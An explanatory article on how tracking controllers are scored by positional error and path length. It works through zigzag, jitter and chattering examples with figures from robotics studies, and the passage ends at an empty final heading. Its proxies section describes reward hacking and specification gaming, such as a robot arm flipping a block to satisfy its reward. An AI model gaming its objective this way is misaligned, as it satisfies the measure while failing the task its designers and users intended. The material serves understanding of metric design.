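# How a single tracking metric can be gamed: positional error, path length and why they are paired

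## What is a tracking task, and how is it scored?

In a tracking task, one thing has to follow another, such as a delivery robot following a planned route or a camera drone following a cyclist. The follower is the thing being controlled, which can be a physical robot, a program or a simulated agent. The reference trajectory is the path it has to follow and the target's position on that path at each moment.

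Evaluators commonly score the follower on two measures. Positional error is the distance between the follower and the reference, averaged over the run. Path length is the total distance the follower travelled, which evaluators usually compare with the length of the reference. Either measure can be misleading on its own. A follower can keep its positional error low while swinging from side to side and travelling much farther than the reference. It can also match the reference's path length exactly while moving in the wrong direction. These failures are a simple, calculable example of a wider problem in artificial intelligence, where a system scores well on what its designers measure but fails at the task they intended.

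### A task simple enough to calculate with

*Evolving neural networks to follow trajectories of arbitrary complexity* (Inden and Jost, 2019) uses a minimal version of the task. A target point starts at the origin of an infinite plane and moves 0.1 units per time step. Every 30 steps, it takes one of 16 directions at random. The agent also starts at the origin and can move up to 0.2 units per step, twice the target's speed. The neural network that controls the agent receives only a constant signal and a series of timing signals, each on for 20 steps. Because the agent cannot sense the target, the network has to encode the whole route.

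At each step, the agent earns 1 minus its distance from the target, so an agent exactly on the target earns 1 point and one that is 0.5 away earns half a point. The run ends if the distance exceeds 1.0.

Inden and Jost evolved these networks rather than programming the route into them. Their algorithm scores a population of 300 networks, keeps the best 5 percent, fills the next generation with mutated copies of them, and repeats this 3,500 times. With their full method, the agents followed the target for 11,604 steps on average, or about 387 straight segments, compared with about 111 steps for NEAT, the standard technique they built on. This is an impressive result for evolving complex behaviour, which was their subject, but the only aspect of movement in the fitness function is the distance at each step. Inden and Jost note that an agent can leave the trajectory as long as it does not go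 too far, and they suggest shrinking the survival radius and the speeds together to get more accuracy.

### Positional error

Write $p_t$ for the follower's position at step $t$ and $r_t$ for the reference position at the same step. The error at that step is the straight-line distance $e_t = \lVert p_t - r_t \rVert$. Over $n$ steps there are two usual ways to boil the errors down to one number:

$$\text{mean error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t \qquad\qquad \text{root-mean-square error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2}$$

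*You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski, 2026) gives the mean error and the root-mean-square error as the classical scores for odometry, a vehicle's running estimate of its own position. For odometry, the formulas use the estimated track in place of the follower's. In the paper's example, a robot is off by 2 cm at three measurements in a row, and both scores are 2 cm. The scores differ when the errors are uneven. Errors of 0, 0 and 6 cm also have a mean of 2 cm, but the root-mean-square error is about 3.5 cm because squaring gives the large error more weight.

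Inden and Jost's fitness is another form of mean error. A run of $n$ steps inside the radius scores $n$ times (1 minus the mean error), so an agent can score higher by staying closer or by surviving longer. Surviving longer can easily matter more. In an invented example, an agent that averages 0.3 from the target for 1,000 steps scores 700, while one that tracks perfectly but loses the route after 600 steps scores 600.

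Both formulas treat each step separately, so reordering the errors does not change the score. An agent that stays 0.2 to the left of its target gets the same mean error as one that alternates between 0.2 left and 0.2 right, although the two move quite differently.

### The target's position now, or the nearest point of its path

The error above depends on time, since it compares the follower's position with the target's current position. Many controllers don't use a timed reference. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Constrained Output Path Following* (2015) distinguishes trajectory tracking, where the reference fixes "when to be where", from path following, where the reference is only a curve and the controller chooses its timing along it. *A Universal Formulation for Path-Parametric Planning and Control* (2024) argues for path following because it copes better with disturbances. A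 robot that has been held up can continue from where it is instead of chasing a reference that has moved ahead.

Published evaluations differ in the same way. *GeoMind* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, includes a "target tracking error", the mean distance between the tip of the arm and the target at the same time step. In *Planner–Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation*, Saeed, Saleh and colleagues (2026) scored a one-tenth-scale car by cross-track error, the distance from the car to the nearest segment of its planned path. They measured errors of 34 to 144 mm on the real car, in a corridor with a median width of 0.67 m.

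Scoring a follower against the target's current position rewards different behaviour from scoring it against the nearest point of the target's path. If an agent in Inden and Jost's task never moves, the target leaves in a straight line at 0.1 per step and is out of range after about ten steps, which ends the run with about 5 points earned. If the same agent is scored against the nearest point of the path, its error stays at zero because it is standing on the path. An agent that shuttled back and forth along the path, or drove it backwards, would also have zero error.

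Engineers who use the nearest point know this and add something to keep the vehicle moving. *Gaussian Process-Augmented Model Predictive Contouring Control for 6-DoF Trajectory Tracking* (Dörner, Troni and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a small underwater vehicle. It splits the position error into a lag error along the path and a contouring error across it, and a separate term in the objective encourages progress. The researchers then evaluated the vehicle by measuring its error against the closest point on the path. That is reasonable when the controller already pushes the vehicle forward, but this error would be a poor choice as the only thing to optimise.

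Scoring by time also has a drawback, because the clocks have to agree. Daum, De Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Trajectories from Positions Alone*, found a case where a timing offset of a tenth of a second or less raised the measured error from 1.86 cm to 3.06 cm, an increase of 65 percent. Nabi Pour, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative study on the accuracy & repeatability of mobile robotic platforms*, had the same problem with industrial robots. Their KUKA KMR, a wheeled base with a robot arm, was off by an average of 17.6 mm across its path but appeared to be off by about 148 mm along it. They do not trust the larger figure, since the robot and the laser tracker that measured it ran on separate clocks. At the robot's top speed of 0.47 m/s, a difference of a third of a second between the clocks would be enough to account for all 148 mm.

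### Path length and length ratio

Path length adds up the distances between successive positions:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{n-1} \lVert p_{t+1} - p_t \rVert$$

The length ratio is the follower's path length divided by the reference's. It is 1 when the lengths match, above 1 when the follower travelled too far, and below 1 when it did not travel far enough. In Inden and Jost's task, the target moves 0.1 per step and the agent moves at most 0.2, so the ratio can range from 0 to 2.

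Papers use different names for the ratio of path lengths and put different reference paths in the denominator. *CoFL* (2026), on robots that navigate from spoken-style instructions, uses a "path length ratio" between the predicted trajectory and an annotated one. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) divides the robot's path length by that of the shortest collision-free route with the obstacle moved out of the way, so any excess above 1 measures the detour around the obstacle. Daum and colleagues use the absolute difference between the ratio and 1, which they call drift error. It is zero when the two lengths match and grows as the path becomes longer or shorter than the reference.

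Path length needs a reference because a shorter path is not always better. *I2O2I-Nav* (2026), a benchmark for robots that go from one building to another, reports raw trajectory length but does not rank shorter trajectories as better, because a robot that fails early may hardly have travelled.

Path length is also hard to measure accurately because every spurious wobble in the recorded positions adds distance, whereas position errors partly cancel in an average of signed errors. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), a study of simulated eye surgery, compared path lengths rebuilt from recorded positions with the simulator's internal odometer. The rebuilt lengths were 5 percent too high when people moved the instrument by hand and 29 percent too high when they used a remote-control device, where trials ran three times as long at a quarter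 of the speed. Smoothing the data did not solve the problem because it also removed real hand movements. So a ratio above 1 can come from a detour, from measurement noise, or from jitter, which is rapid back-and-forth variation in the follower's actions or positions, often too small to see as a zigzag.

### What each score lets through

If positional error is the only score, a follower can zigzag around the target's path. The score measures how far the follower strays at each step, which may be very little, but not the extra distance it travels. Exact following still scores best, but weaving can score almost as well, so a designer who looks only at the score could miss it.

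Path length has a worse hole. Imagine an agent that sets off directly away from the target at 0.1 per step and never turns. Its length ratio is exactly 1, the same as a perfect follower's, and no amount of care in reading the score will separate the two. (This agent is hypothetical. Inden and Jost selected on distance, and their survival radius would have ended its run within a few steps.)

The obvious remedy is to use both positional error and path length. The weaving agent has a length ratio well above 1, and the runaway agent has a very large positional error. Scores like these, where each constrains what the other leaves free, are called complementary objectives.

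### Proxies, and what happens when they become targets

Both scores are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the designer wants. OpenAI gives the usual reason for optimising a proxy, which is that the true objective is often difficult or costly to measure. In OpenAI's own case, the true objective was how helpful or accurate a language model's answers were, and the proxy was a second model trained to predict human judgements of those answers.

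A degenerate solution is behaviour that scores well on the proxy but fails the intended task. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe an example with a robot arm and Lego bricks. The designers wanted the arm to put a red block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. The reward did not require the red block to be upright or on top of the blue one, much as path length does not require the follower to be in any particular place.

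Krakovna and colleagues call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal objective without achieving its purpose. When the objective is a reward, it is commonly called reward hacking, though Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, note that some people use that name only for what happens during training and others use it for any exploited score. They count an action as specification gaming if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the score itself is flawed from cases where the agent exploits a bug or gap in its environment, but describes the boundary as fuzzy. The runaway follower belongs with the flawed scores, because it can occur even in a flawless simulator.

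The zigzag is harder to classify. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a list of cases first posted in 2018, includes only clear hacks and excludes solutions that are merely suboptimal. By that standard, a robot that zigzags only because its motors are badly tuned is not gaming the score. To call the zigzag gaming, we need some evidence that the scoring contributed to it, for instance that training kept the zigzag because removing it barely improved the score.

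According to Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *GeoMind* uses tracking error as a measure, an auxiliary diagnostic to read alongside other results. Inden and Jost optimised nearly the same quantity, which made it a target. Each of their runs had 300 networks and 3,500 generations, or roughly a million evaluations, and the distance score decided which networks had offspring. If an odd way of moving scores well, a search of that size has a fair chance of finding it, whereas an engineer who tests one ordinary robot will probably never see it.

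The strength of the optimisation also matters. The simplest method OpenAI discusses is to draw a number of answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Drawing more answers optimises the proxy more strongly. In OpenAI's work on tasks such as summarisation, which used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the true objective typically began to fall only when optimisation was as strong as picking the best of about 60,000 answers. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a better algorithm can make a slightly wrong objective more dangerous, because it can find an intricate solution that a weaker one would have missed.

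One defence against gaming is to leave some measurements out of the training objective. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, advises developers to log the real task metrics separately from the training reward. Someone who trains a follower on positional error alone can also record its length ratio, and a ratio of 1.6 would be a good reason to look at the path. Adding the length ratio to the training objective constrains the follower directly, but the ratio then becomes a target and is no longer an independent check.

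## Why does positional error alone leave room for zigzagging?

A follower that weaves around its target's path is never far from the target, so its positional error stays small however far it travels. For example, suppose a target moves in a straight line for 100 m at 1 m/s. The follower keeps level with it but zigzags at 45 degrees to the line, turning back whenever it is 10 cm to either side. Its distance from the target varies steadily between 0 and 10 cm, so its mean error is 5 cm. At 45 degrees it moves a metre sideways for every metre forward, so by Pythagoras it travels √2 m, or about 1.414 m, for each metre the target moves, and 141.4 m over the whole run.

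The error depends only on the width of the zigzag, and the length only on its angle. If the follower turns back at a distance $A$ from the line and travels at an angle $\theta$ to it, then

$$\text{mean error} = \frac{A}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{path length} = \frac{100\text{ m}}{\cos\theta}$$

A follower that turns back at 1 cm instead of 10 cm has a mean error of 5 mm, but it still travels 141.4 m because it makes ten times as many zigzags, each a tenth the size. At 60 degrees, the length doubles to 200 m and the error doesn't change. So a tiny positional error puts no upper limit on the distance travelled.

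In practice, the limit is how fast the follower can turn. The 10 cm zigzag needs five turns per second, which a small robot might manage, and the 1 cm zigzag needs fifty. A simulated agent can turn once per time step. In Inden and Jost's task, where the target moves 0.1 per step, an agent could move 0.1 forward and 0.1 sideways each step, landing alternately 0.05 to the left and 0.05 to the right of the target. It would earn 0.95 points per step instead of 1 and travel 41 percent farther than the target. At its top speed of 0.2 per step, it could travel twice as far as the target and still earn about 0.91 points per step.

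### The staircase paradox

The zigzag is a version of an old geometry puzzle about a square with sides of length 1. A staircase of horizontal and vertical steps from one end of the square's diagonal to the other has length 2, because the horizontal parts add up to 1 and so do the vertical parts. Smaller steps bring the staircase closer to the diagonal, until the eye can't tell them apart, but the staircase's length stays 2 while the diagonal's is about 1.414. The ratio is √2 again, because a staircase seen along its diagonal is a 45-degree zigzag.

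*What is differential geometry* (2020), a textbook, proves that length is lower semicontinuous. This means that if a sequence of curves converges to a limiting curve, their lengths may stay well above the length of the limit, but they cannot settle below it.

The proof is short, and it also gives a usable bound. Choose some checkpoints on the reference and add up the straight-line distances between successive ones. If the follower is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each checkpoint when the target is there, each of those distances can shrink by at most $2\varepsilon$. With $k$ distances in the sum,

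$$\text{follower's length} \;\ge\; \text{sum of the checkpoint distances} - 2k\varepsilon$$

As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the right-hand side approaches the sum, and with enough checkpoints the sum is as close as we like to the reference length. On the straight 100 m path, two checkpoints are enough. A follower within 10 cm of the target at the start and the finish must travel at least 99.8 m. No similar argument gives an upper bound, because checkpoints don't limit how far the follower travels between them.

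A nearby path can be much shorter than the reference if the reference has many small turns. Suppose the target makes the 10 cm zigzag and the follower goes straight down the middle. The follower's mean error is 5 cm, and it travels 100 m instead of 141.4 m. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem is about errors that shrink towards zero, and 5 cm is not small compared with the zigzags. A follower that came within a few millimetres of every corner would have to make nearly all the turns.

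The staircase's direction is wrong because its steps run at 45 degrees to the diagonal, however small they are. *On length measures of planar closed curves* (2020) makes this precise by recording how much of a curve's length points in each direction. It gives an example of two closed curves that lie very close together. One travels only diagonally and the other only horizontally and vertically, and their lengths are about 5.7 and 8. The paper notes that closeness in position does not make these records of direction agree, but that they do agree if the directions of travel also converge. Scoring either the follower's velocity or its path length would therefore catch the zigzag.

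### A small penalty is not a reward

Exact following still gets the best positional score as long as the follower can match the target's speed and knows where the target is, so the score doesn't necessarily encourage zigzagging.

Other differences between followers can easily outweigh the small penalty for weaving. In Inden and Jost's task, which also rewards survival, a 45-degree weaver that lasts 1,000 steps scores 950 points, while a perfect tracker that lasts 940 steps scores 940. Selection on this score would favor the weaver, even though weaving lowered its score by 50 points. Later mutations might straighten its path, since that would still raise the score, but the selection pressure to do so is modest.

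With squared error, shrinking an already small zigzag gains even less. Reducing the zigzag from 10 cm to 1 cm cuts the mean error by a factor of ten and the mean squared error by a factor of a hundred. Little squared error then remains, although the follower may be travelling just as far as before. An optimiser that stops when further gains are negligible could stop there.

That explains how a zigzag might persist, but not why one would appear. Weaving is the better choice only if something stops the follower from simply matching the target. Two simple examples are a speed the follower cannot reduce and unreliable readings.

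### A follower that cannot slow down

Suppose the follower always moves at 1.414 m/s while the target moves at 1 m/s. If the follower flies straight along the target's path, it gains 0.414 m every second and finishes the 100-second run 41.4 m ahead, with a mean error of 20.7 m. If it zigzags at 45 degrees, its forward speed is 1 m/s, so it stays level with the target. With turns every 0.2 seconds, its mean error is 5 cm. Faster turning reduces the error further but can't eliminate it, because zero error would require the follower to move at the target's speed.

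Here weaving does better on positional error by a factor of about 400, but it has the same length score as circling or flying away. The follower travels 141.4 m in 100 seconds in all three cases, so its length ratio is always 1.414.

Fixed-wing drones have this problem because they stall if they fly too slowly. Oliveira and Encarnação (2012), in *Ground Target Tracking Control System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, describe another group's earlier controller that deliberately makes the drone weave. When the drone and its target have similar speeds, the drone flies a sine wave centred on the target's path, with an amplitude that depends on both speeds. When the drone is much faster, it loiters around the target instead. Oliveira and Encarnação's own controller has the drone follow a moving circle centred on the target. They keep the airspeed constant, partly for safety, and they tested the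 method in real flights.

The operators want the drone near the target, and since it can't slow down, weaving or circling is a sensible way to stay close. It would be odd to call this specification gaming. The same track would be a fault in a wheeled robot that could have driven straight. Distinguishing the two cases by positional error or length ratio requires some knowledge of what the vehicle can do.

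*Collaborative target-tracking control using multiple autonomous fixed-wing UAVs with constant speeds* (Sun, 2018) describes another approach, which controls the headings of a group of constant-speed aircraft so that their average position follows the target. It reports a test with three fixed-wing drones tracking a rotorcraft. The average position can move more slowly than any aircraft in the group. If two drones fly mirror-image zigzags on either side of the target, the point midway between them stays on the target and travels 100 m, while each drone flies 141.4 m. The midpoint would therefore score perfectly on both positional error and path length. Scoring the average position may be fine if the group is what matters, but an evaluator who cares about fuel should score each aircraft separately.

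### A follower with noisy readings

The second obstacle is uncertainty. Suppose the follower can move at any speed but has to locate the target using a sensor that gives a reading every 0.1 seconds. Each reading is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m in each of the two directions. The target again moves in a straight line at 1 m/s, or 0.1 m between readings. The follower averages its last $k$ readings and moves to the average position.

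The designer has to choose $k$. A larger $k$ cancels more of the noise, but it also puts the follower further behind, since the older readings show where the target used to be. The lag is $0.05(k-1)$ metres, and the remaining noise in each direction has a standard deviation of $0.2/\sqrt{k}$. Combining them gives

$$\text{root-mean-square error} = \sqrt{\big(0.05(k-1)\big)^2 + \frac{0.08}{k}}$$

The path length depends on how much the average jumps from one reading to the next. Two successive averages share all but one of their readings, so the random part of each step is the newest reading's error minus that of the reading just dropped, divided by $k$. Its standard deviation is about $0.28/k$ in each direction. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the results are:

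| Readings averaged ($k$) | Root-mean-square error | Mean error | Distance travelled per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 m | 0.25 m | 365 m |
| 2 | 0.21 m | 0.18 m | 199 m |
| 3 | 0.19 m | 0.17 m | 149 m |
| 4 | 0.21 m | 0.19 m | 128 m |
| 5 | 0.24 m | 0.22 m | 118 m |
| 9 | 0.41 m | 0.41 m | 105 m |

$k=3$ gives the lowest error on either measure, so a designer who looks only at positional error will choose a follower that travels 49 percent too far. Averaging nine readings brings the path within about 5 percent of the right length but more than doubles the error, nearly all of which is then lag.

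A length score is useful for this follower, unlike for the constant-speed drone. Going from three readings to four adds about 1.5 cm of error but saves 21 m of travel. Most designers would accept that trade if they could see it, but the positional score shows only the added error.

The result also depends on the follower being rather simple. A follower that fits a straight line through its last 20 readings and goes to the end of that line has a root-mean-square error of 0.12 m and travels about 110 m. This is a smaller error and a shorter path than the three-reading average gives, because the line accounts for the target's motion and removes the lag. It works this well only while the target keeps going straight, because after a sharp turn the fitted line would mix old and new directions for the next two seconds. On a route like Inden and Jost's, which can turn every 30 steps, a designer would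 have to use fewer readings and accept more jitter.

Noise in the recorded positions also adds length, as it did in the eye-surgery study. In *Why GPS makes distances bigger than they are*, Ranacher, Brunauer and colleagues (2015) prove that random errors in two recorded positions make the distance between them too large on average, unless the errors are effectively identical. Similar errors largely cancel. To test this, the researchers had a pedestrian walk 25 times around a square with markers a metre apart, recording 1,000 positions in about an hour. The distances were more exaggerated when more time had passed between the two readings, because their errors were less similar. Averaging straightens the follower's path so quickly for the same reason, because successive averages that share more readings have more similar errors.

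Recording positions too rarely can make the measured path too short. Ranacher and colleagues mention earlier work on fishing vessels in which frequent GPS readings overstated the distance travelled and infrequent ones understated it. In the 10 cm zigzag, the follower crosses the target's line every 0.2 seconds. If a logger happened to record the follower's position only at each crossing, an evaluator would see zero error and a path of exactly 100 m, and would miss the zigzag altogether.

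### Buying a better score with extra length

In the noisy example, the follower with the lowest error travels farther to achieve it. A longer path can also improve scores that have nothing to do with tracking. In *On Minimal Energy Trajectories*, Bruckstein and Netravali (1990) examined how to draw the smoothest curve that leaves one point going straight up and arrives at a second point going straight down, a problem from computer graphics. Smoothness is usually scored by energy, which is the squared curvature added up along the curve, where curvature is how sharply the curve bends. An earlier paper by Horn had shown that the answer is not the semicircle most people would expect.

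Bruckstein and Netravali explain that the energy does not penalise length. A longer curve can have less energy because it can turn more gently. For example, a full circle of radius $R$ has energy $2\pi/R$, so doubling its size halves its energy, although its shape is no smoother. Extra length can also leave the energy unchanged. If two points are 1 unit apart, the semicircle between them has length 1.57 and energy 6.28. A curve that goes straight up for 1 unit, makes the same semicircle, then comes straight down has more than twice the length and exactly the same energy.

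One remedy is to multiply the energy by the curve's length. The product is at least the square of the total angle turned, which is $\pi^2$ for a half-turn, and a curve reaches that minimum only if it bends equally along its whole length. The semicircle is then the best curve, as intuition suggests. Fixing the length in advance is less reliable, since it produces the semicircle only if the designer happens to choose $\pi/2$.

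Positional error detects a long, gentle detour but misses a zigzag. A curvature score would do the reverse, because a zigzag consists almost entirely of sharp turns. Neither score limits path length itself, but an optimiser can add length only in ways that the score it is given doesn't penalise.

### Chattering, when effort is free

Control theorists have a much older example of oscillation that really is optimal. In Fuller's problem, a follower has to reach a target and stay there. The designer limits its acceleration but puts no price on using it, and scores only the squared distance from the target, added up over time. With $x$ for the distance and $u$ for the acceleration, the problem is

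$$\text{minimise} \int x(t)^2\,dt \qquad \text{where } \ddot{x} = u \text{ and } -1 \le u \le 1$$

The best solution always uses full acceleration in one direction or the other, and it switches the direction of acceleration infinitely many times before the follower comes to rest on the target at a fixed, finite time. Control theorists call this chattering. Lokutsievskiy and Zelikin (2025), in *Finsler and sub-Finsler geodesics with chattering*, give the exact pattern, in which each gap between switches is about 0.242 times as long as the one before. Because the gaps shrink at this rate, their total length is finite.

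To see why overshooting helps, suppose the follower starts at rest 1 m from the target and can accelerate or brake at 1 m/s². It could stop on the target by accelerating for one second and braking for one second, but the optimal plan starts braking about 0.03 seconds later. The follower then gets through the early part of the journey, where the squared error is large, slightly sooner. In exchange, it overshoots by 5.9 cm, where the squared error is tiny. Returning from there is the same problem on a smaller scale, so the optimal plan overshoots again, this time by about 3 mm, and so on without end.

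This switching improves the score by only 0.35 percent over the obvious plan. The gain can also be small in related problems. *Chattering Phenomena in Time-Optimal Control for High-Order Chain-of-Integrator Systems* (2024) gives an example where the aim is to finish as quickly as possible. The chattering solution takes 12.6645 units of time and a competing method takes 12.6667, a difference of 0.017 percent. In other cases, according to the paper, smoother trajectories can be slower by a much larger margin, so engineers can't assume that chattering is always safe to ignore.

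Unlike the 45-degree zigzag, chattering adds very little distance because its swings shrink so fast. In the example above, the follower travels about 1.12 m to cover 1 m. The first overshoot accounts for nearly all of the excess, and the infinitely many later ones together add less than a centimetre. A length score would therefore hardly reflect the switching, even though the follower changes its acceleration infinitely many times, which wears out motors and gears.

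Caponigro, Ghezzi and colleagues (2013), in *Regularization of chattering phenomena via bounded variation controls*, propose suppressing chattering by adding a small penalty on the control's total variation, which is the total size of all its changes. For a control that only switches between two extremes, the penalty is proportional to the number of switches. Infinitely many switches would incur an infinite penalty, so the best solution makes finitely many. They prove that as the weight of the penalty shrinks towards zero, this solution's value on the original objective approaches the true optimum, so a designer can suppress the chattering with very little loss of performance. They also point out that chattering is common in optimal control, not just in Fuller's example. Jitter in trained controllers may have a similar cause when the training score doesn't penalize effort.

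## Do trained controllers zigzag or jitter when only tracking is scored?

Controllers trained only to track often jitter. In simulation, they tend to send their motors rapidly alternating commands, and several research teams have measured this because it causes problems on real robots. There is much less evidence of wide, visible zigzags, and none of the studies below reports a length ratio.

### A humanoid with and without smoothness penalties

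In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test. They trained neural networks to make a simulated 80 kg humanoid robot copy recordings of human movement. Their baseline reward gave credit for tracking and subtracted penalties for effort, abrupt changes in the commands, and exceeding physical limits such as maximum torque. They also trained a version whose reward kept only the tracking credit and the penalties for exceeding physical limits.

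In two further versions, they left those penalties out of the reward but discouraged abrupt commands through the loss function, the quantity that the training algorithm minimises as it adjusts the network. One used CAPS, which penalises the difference between successive commands. The other used Grad-CAPS, which penalises changes in that difference, so a command that rises steadily is not penalised.

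Jiang and colleagues tested all four on recordings that they had kept out of training, one set drawn at random from a large collection and one chosen to be harder:

| Version | Mean error, random set | Mean error, hard set | Success, random set | Success, hard set | Action rate | High-frequency share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties in the reward | 68.3 mm | 70.4 mm | 98.2% | 91.8% | 0.54 | 0.9% |
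| No smoothness penalties | 66.2 mm | 66.7 mm | 99.5% | 95.3% | 1.46 | 6.3% |
| CAPS | 65.2 mm | 66.6 mm | 98.8% | 93.3% | 0.85 | 1.1% |
| Grad-CAPS | 66.6 mm | 69.2 mm | 99.0% | 93.4% | 0.56 | 0.7% |

The error is the average distance between points on the robot's body and the same points in the reference. Action rate is the average squared change from one command to the next. The last column is the share of variation in the commands that is faster than 8 cycles per second, which is jitter.

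Without the smoothness penalties, the average jitter share was seven times as high. The share rose on 4,309 of the 4,319 clips, so a few difficult movements don't explain the increase. In one clip of a backward run, which all four versions tracked successfully, the commands without the penalties changed about 2.6 times as much from step to step as the baseline's.

Jiang and colleagues consider the jittery controller unfit for a real robot. But it has lower errors than the baseline and succeeds more often, so a designer who saw only the tracking columns would prefer it.

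The jitter does not seem necessary for a lower average error. CAPS has slightly lower errors than the version without penalties, and its action rate is 42 percent lower. Grad-CAPS reduces the jitter to about the baseline level, and below it on 3,441 clips, with lower errors than the baseline. The error differences of a few millimetres are small compared with the variation between clips, so the exact ranking may not mean much.

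The version without smoothness penalties still had the highest success rate, two points ahead of CAPS and Grad-CAPS on the hard set. A clip counts as a success only if the robot stays within fixed limits throughout, including 50 cm for any tracked body part. Some abrupt commands are probably useful when the robot has to jump or change direction quickly.

The experiment removed the effort and abruptness penalties together, so we can't tell how much of the jitter each one had been preventing.

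Jiang and colleagues also saw a slow sway in some clips after they took the penalties out of the reward. Putting more weight on CAPS or Grad-CAPS didn't get rid of it, because both terms penalise slow sways very little. Suppose a controller sends 50 commands per second, and compare a sway at 1 cycle per second with jitter of the same size at 10 cycles per second. The squared change between commands, which CAPS penalises, is about 88 times smaller for the sway, and the quantity that Grad-CAPS penalises is about 7,700 times smaller. A slow sway is also more like the zigzag of the previous section than jitter is.

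### From jittery commands to jittery movement

A robot's body has mass, so it doesn't reproduce every rapid change in its commands. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (Xie, Karol and Hodgins, 2026) measures the commands and the resulting movement separately, using a simulated human character trained to copy recordings of walking, a backflip and a table tennis footwork drill. The unregularised version's reward covers only the character's position, orientation and joint angles, so it is a pure tracking score.

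Their remedy is a penalty on the network's sensitivity. The action Jacobian is a table of how much each command would change if each measurement of the character's state changed slightly. The penalty is the sum of the squares of its entries, and it goes into the loss function, so the reward stays the same. The results, averaged over three training runs, are:

| Movement | Command energy above 10 Hz, tracking only | With the Jacobian penalty | Jerk of the movement, tracking only | With the Jacobian penalty |
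|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 8.8% | 2.1% | 134 | 109 |
| Backflip | 26.6% | 4.0% | 169 | 110 |
| Footwork | 27.1% | 5.6% | 178 | 125 |

Xie and colleagues chose 10 Hz because people typically can't control their movements faster than that. They divide jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, by the peak speed so that fast movements don't automatically count as rough.

The penalty cut the fast part of the commands by a factor of four to seven, but cut the jerk of the movement by only 19 to 35 percent. The character trained only on tracking does move more roughly, but the difference is much smaller in its movement than in its commands.

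The difference in distance travelled could be smaller still. Suppose a robot's hand moves forward at 1 m/s while shaking 1 mm to either side, 10 times per second. The shaking adds about 0.1 percent to its path. A 1 cm shake would add about 9 percent, as would a 1 mm shake if the hand moved forward at only 0.1 m/s. So a controller can have very jittery commands and a length ratio very close to 1, especially if it moves fast. These experiments are therefore good evidence that a controller can jitter and still track well, but weak evidence that scoring only tracking produces the long detours of a 45-degree zigzag.

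### On real machines

Simulated motors don't wear out, and they may follow commands that real ones can't. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy…*, warn that a drone controller trained in simulation can switch from maximum thrust to none between one time step and the next, a hundredth of a second in their simulator. Their training framework, SimpleFlight, adds a reward for smoothness.

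One study compared several kinds of smoothing by flying a small real drone around figure-eights at three speeds. Penalising changes in the commands worked best, with average errors of 1.6, 2.8 and 5.1 cm from slowest to fastest. Penalising the jerk of the drone's movement instead gave errors of 2.4 and 4.7 cm at the two lower speeds, and the drone failed at the highest. A filter that smoothed the commands after training failed at every speed.

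Some of the fast flights failed at half the smoothing weight that Chen and colleagues eventually chose, while heavier weights made the tracking worse. They report no flights without smoothing, so their results are more useful for choosing a remedy than for judging how bad the original problem was.

CAPS (2021) penalizes both changes in the commands over time and the network's sensitivity to small changes in its input. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the first penalty alone could be enough. Their method, CATS, uses only that penalty and steadily increases its weight during training, so that the network can learn the task before it has to do it smoothly.

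In one experiment, Ahn and colleagues had a robot arm move its tip to a target and keep it within a set distance for one second. They deliberately left smoothness penalties out of the reward. In simulation, the arm trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, came within 5 cm and stayed there in 88.5 percent of trials. With CATS, it did so in every trial. Their smoothness score, which rises with the amount of fast variation in the commands, was 4.3 for plain PPO and 0.1 for CATS.

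The researchers then tested one trained controller per method on a real arm with 36 targets. Plain PPO oscillated even more than in simulation and stayed within 10 cm of the target only 8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for CAPS and 72 percent for CATS. All three did badly at 5 cm, where CATS was best with 17 percent.

The target in this task is fixed, so the oscillation is easy to interpret: any movement after the arm arrives is unnecessary distance. The task also shows that a controller can have a success rate of nearly 90 percent in simulation and still oscillate in a way that makes it unusable on real hardware.

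### A tuned arm without a neural network

Oscillation also appears in much simpler controllers. In *Optimization of PID trajectory tracking controller for a 3-DOF robotic manipulator*, Azeez, Abdelhaleem and colleagues (2023) simulated an arm with three half-metre links whose joints had to swing back and forth in smooth waves for five seconds. Each joint had a PID controller, which sets the motor's torque by adding the current error, the error accumulated so far and the error's rate of change, each multiplied by a number called a gain. With three joints, the arm had nine gains to tune.

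Azeez and colleagues used an automatic method to search for the controller gains that minimised a chosen score. When the score was the squared or absolute error, added up over time, the second joint chattered. The chattering disappeared when they used their own score, which combines three squared quantities: the error with a weight of 0.7, its rate of change with 0.2, and the accumulated error with 0.1.

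That makes sense, because a small error that flips rapidly back and forth has a large rate of change. The new score penalizes the flipping even when the arm hardly leaves its path.

However, the choice of score may not fully explain the chattering. Azeez and colleagues tested three other scores based only on error and report no chattering with them. One was the mean absolute error, which should be lowest at the same gains as the absolute error added up over time, since the two differ only by a division by the length of the run, assuming both combine the joints in the same way. The search still found different gains for the two scores.

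In their table of gains, both chattering controllers had the third joint's response to the rate of change set to 65, the highest value the search allowed. In the other four it was between 15 and about 55. The links are connected, so an overly strong response in the third joint could well shake the second. If so, the chattering depended partly on where a fairly short search of 40 rounds stopped. A score that ignores chattering doesn't specifically penalize such gains, but it doesn't force the search to choose them either.

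### Is the score really to blame?

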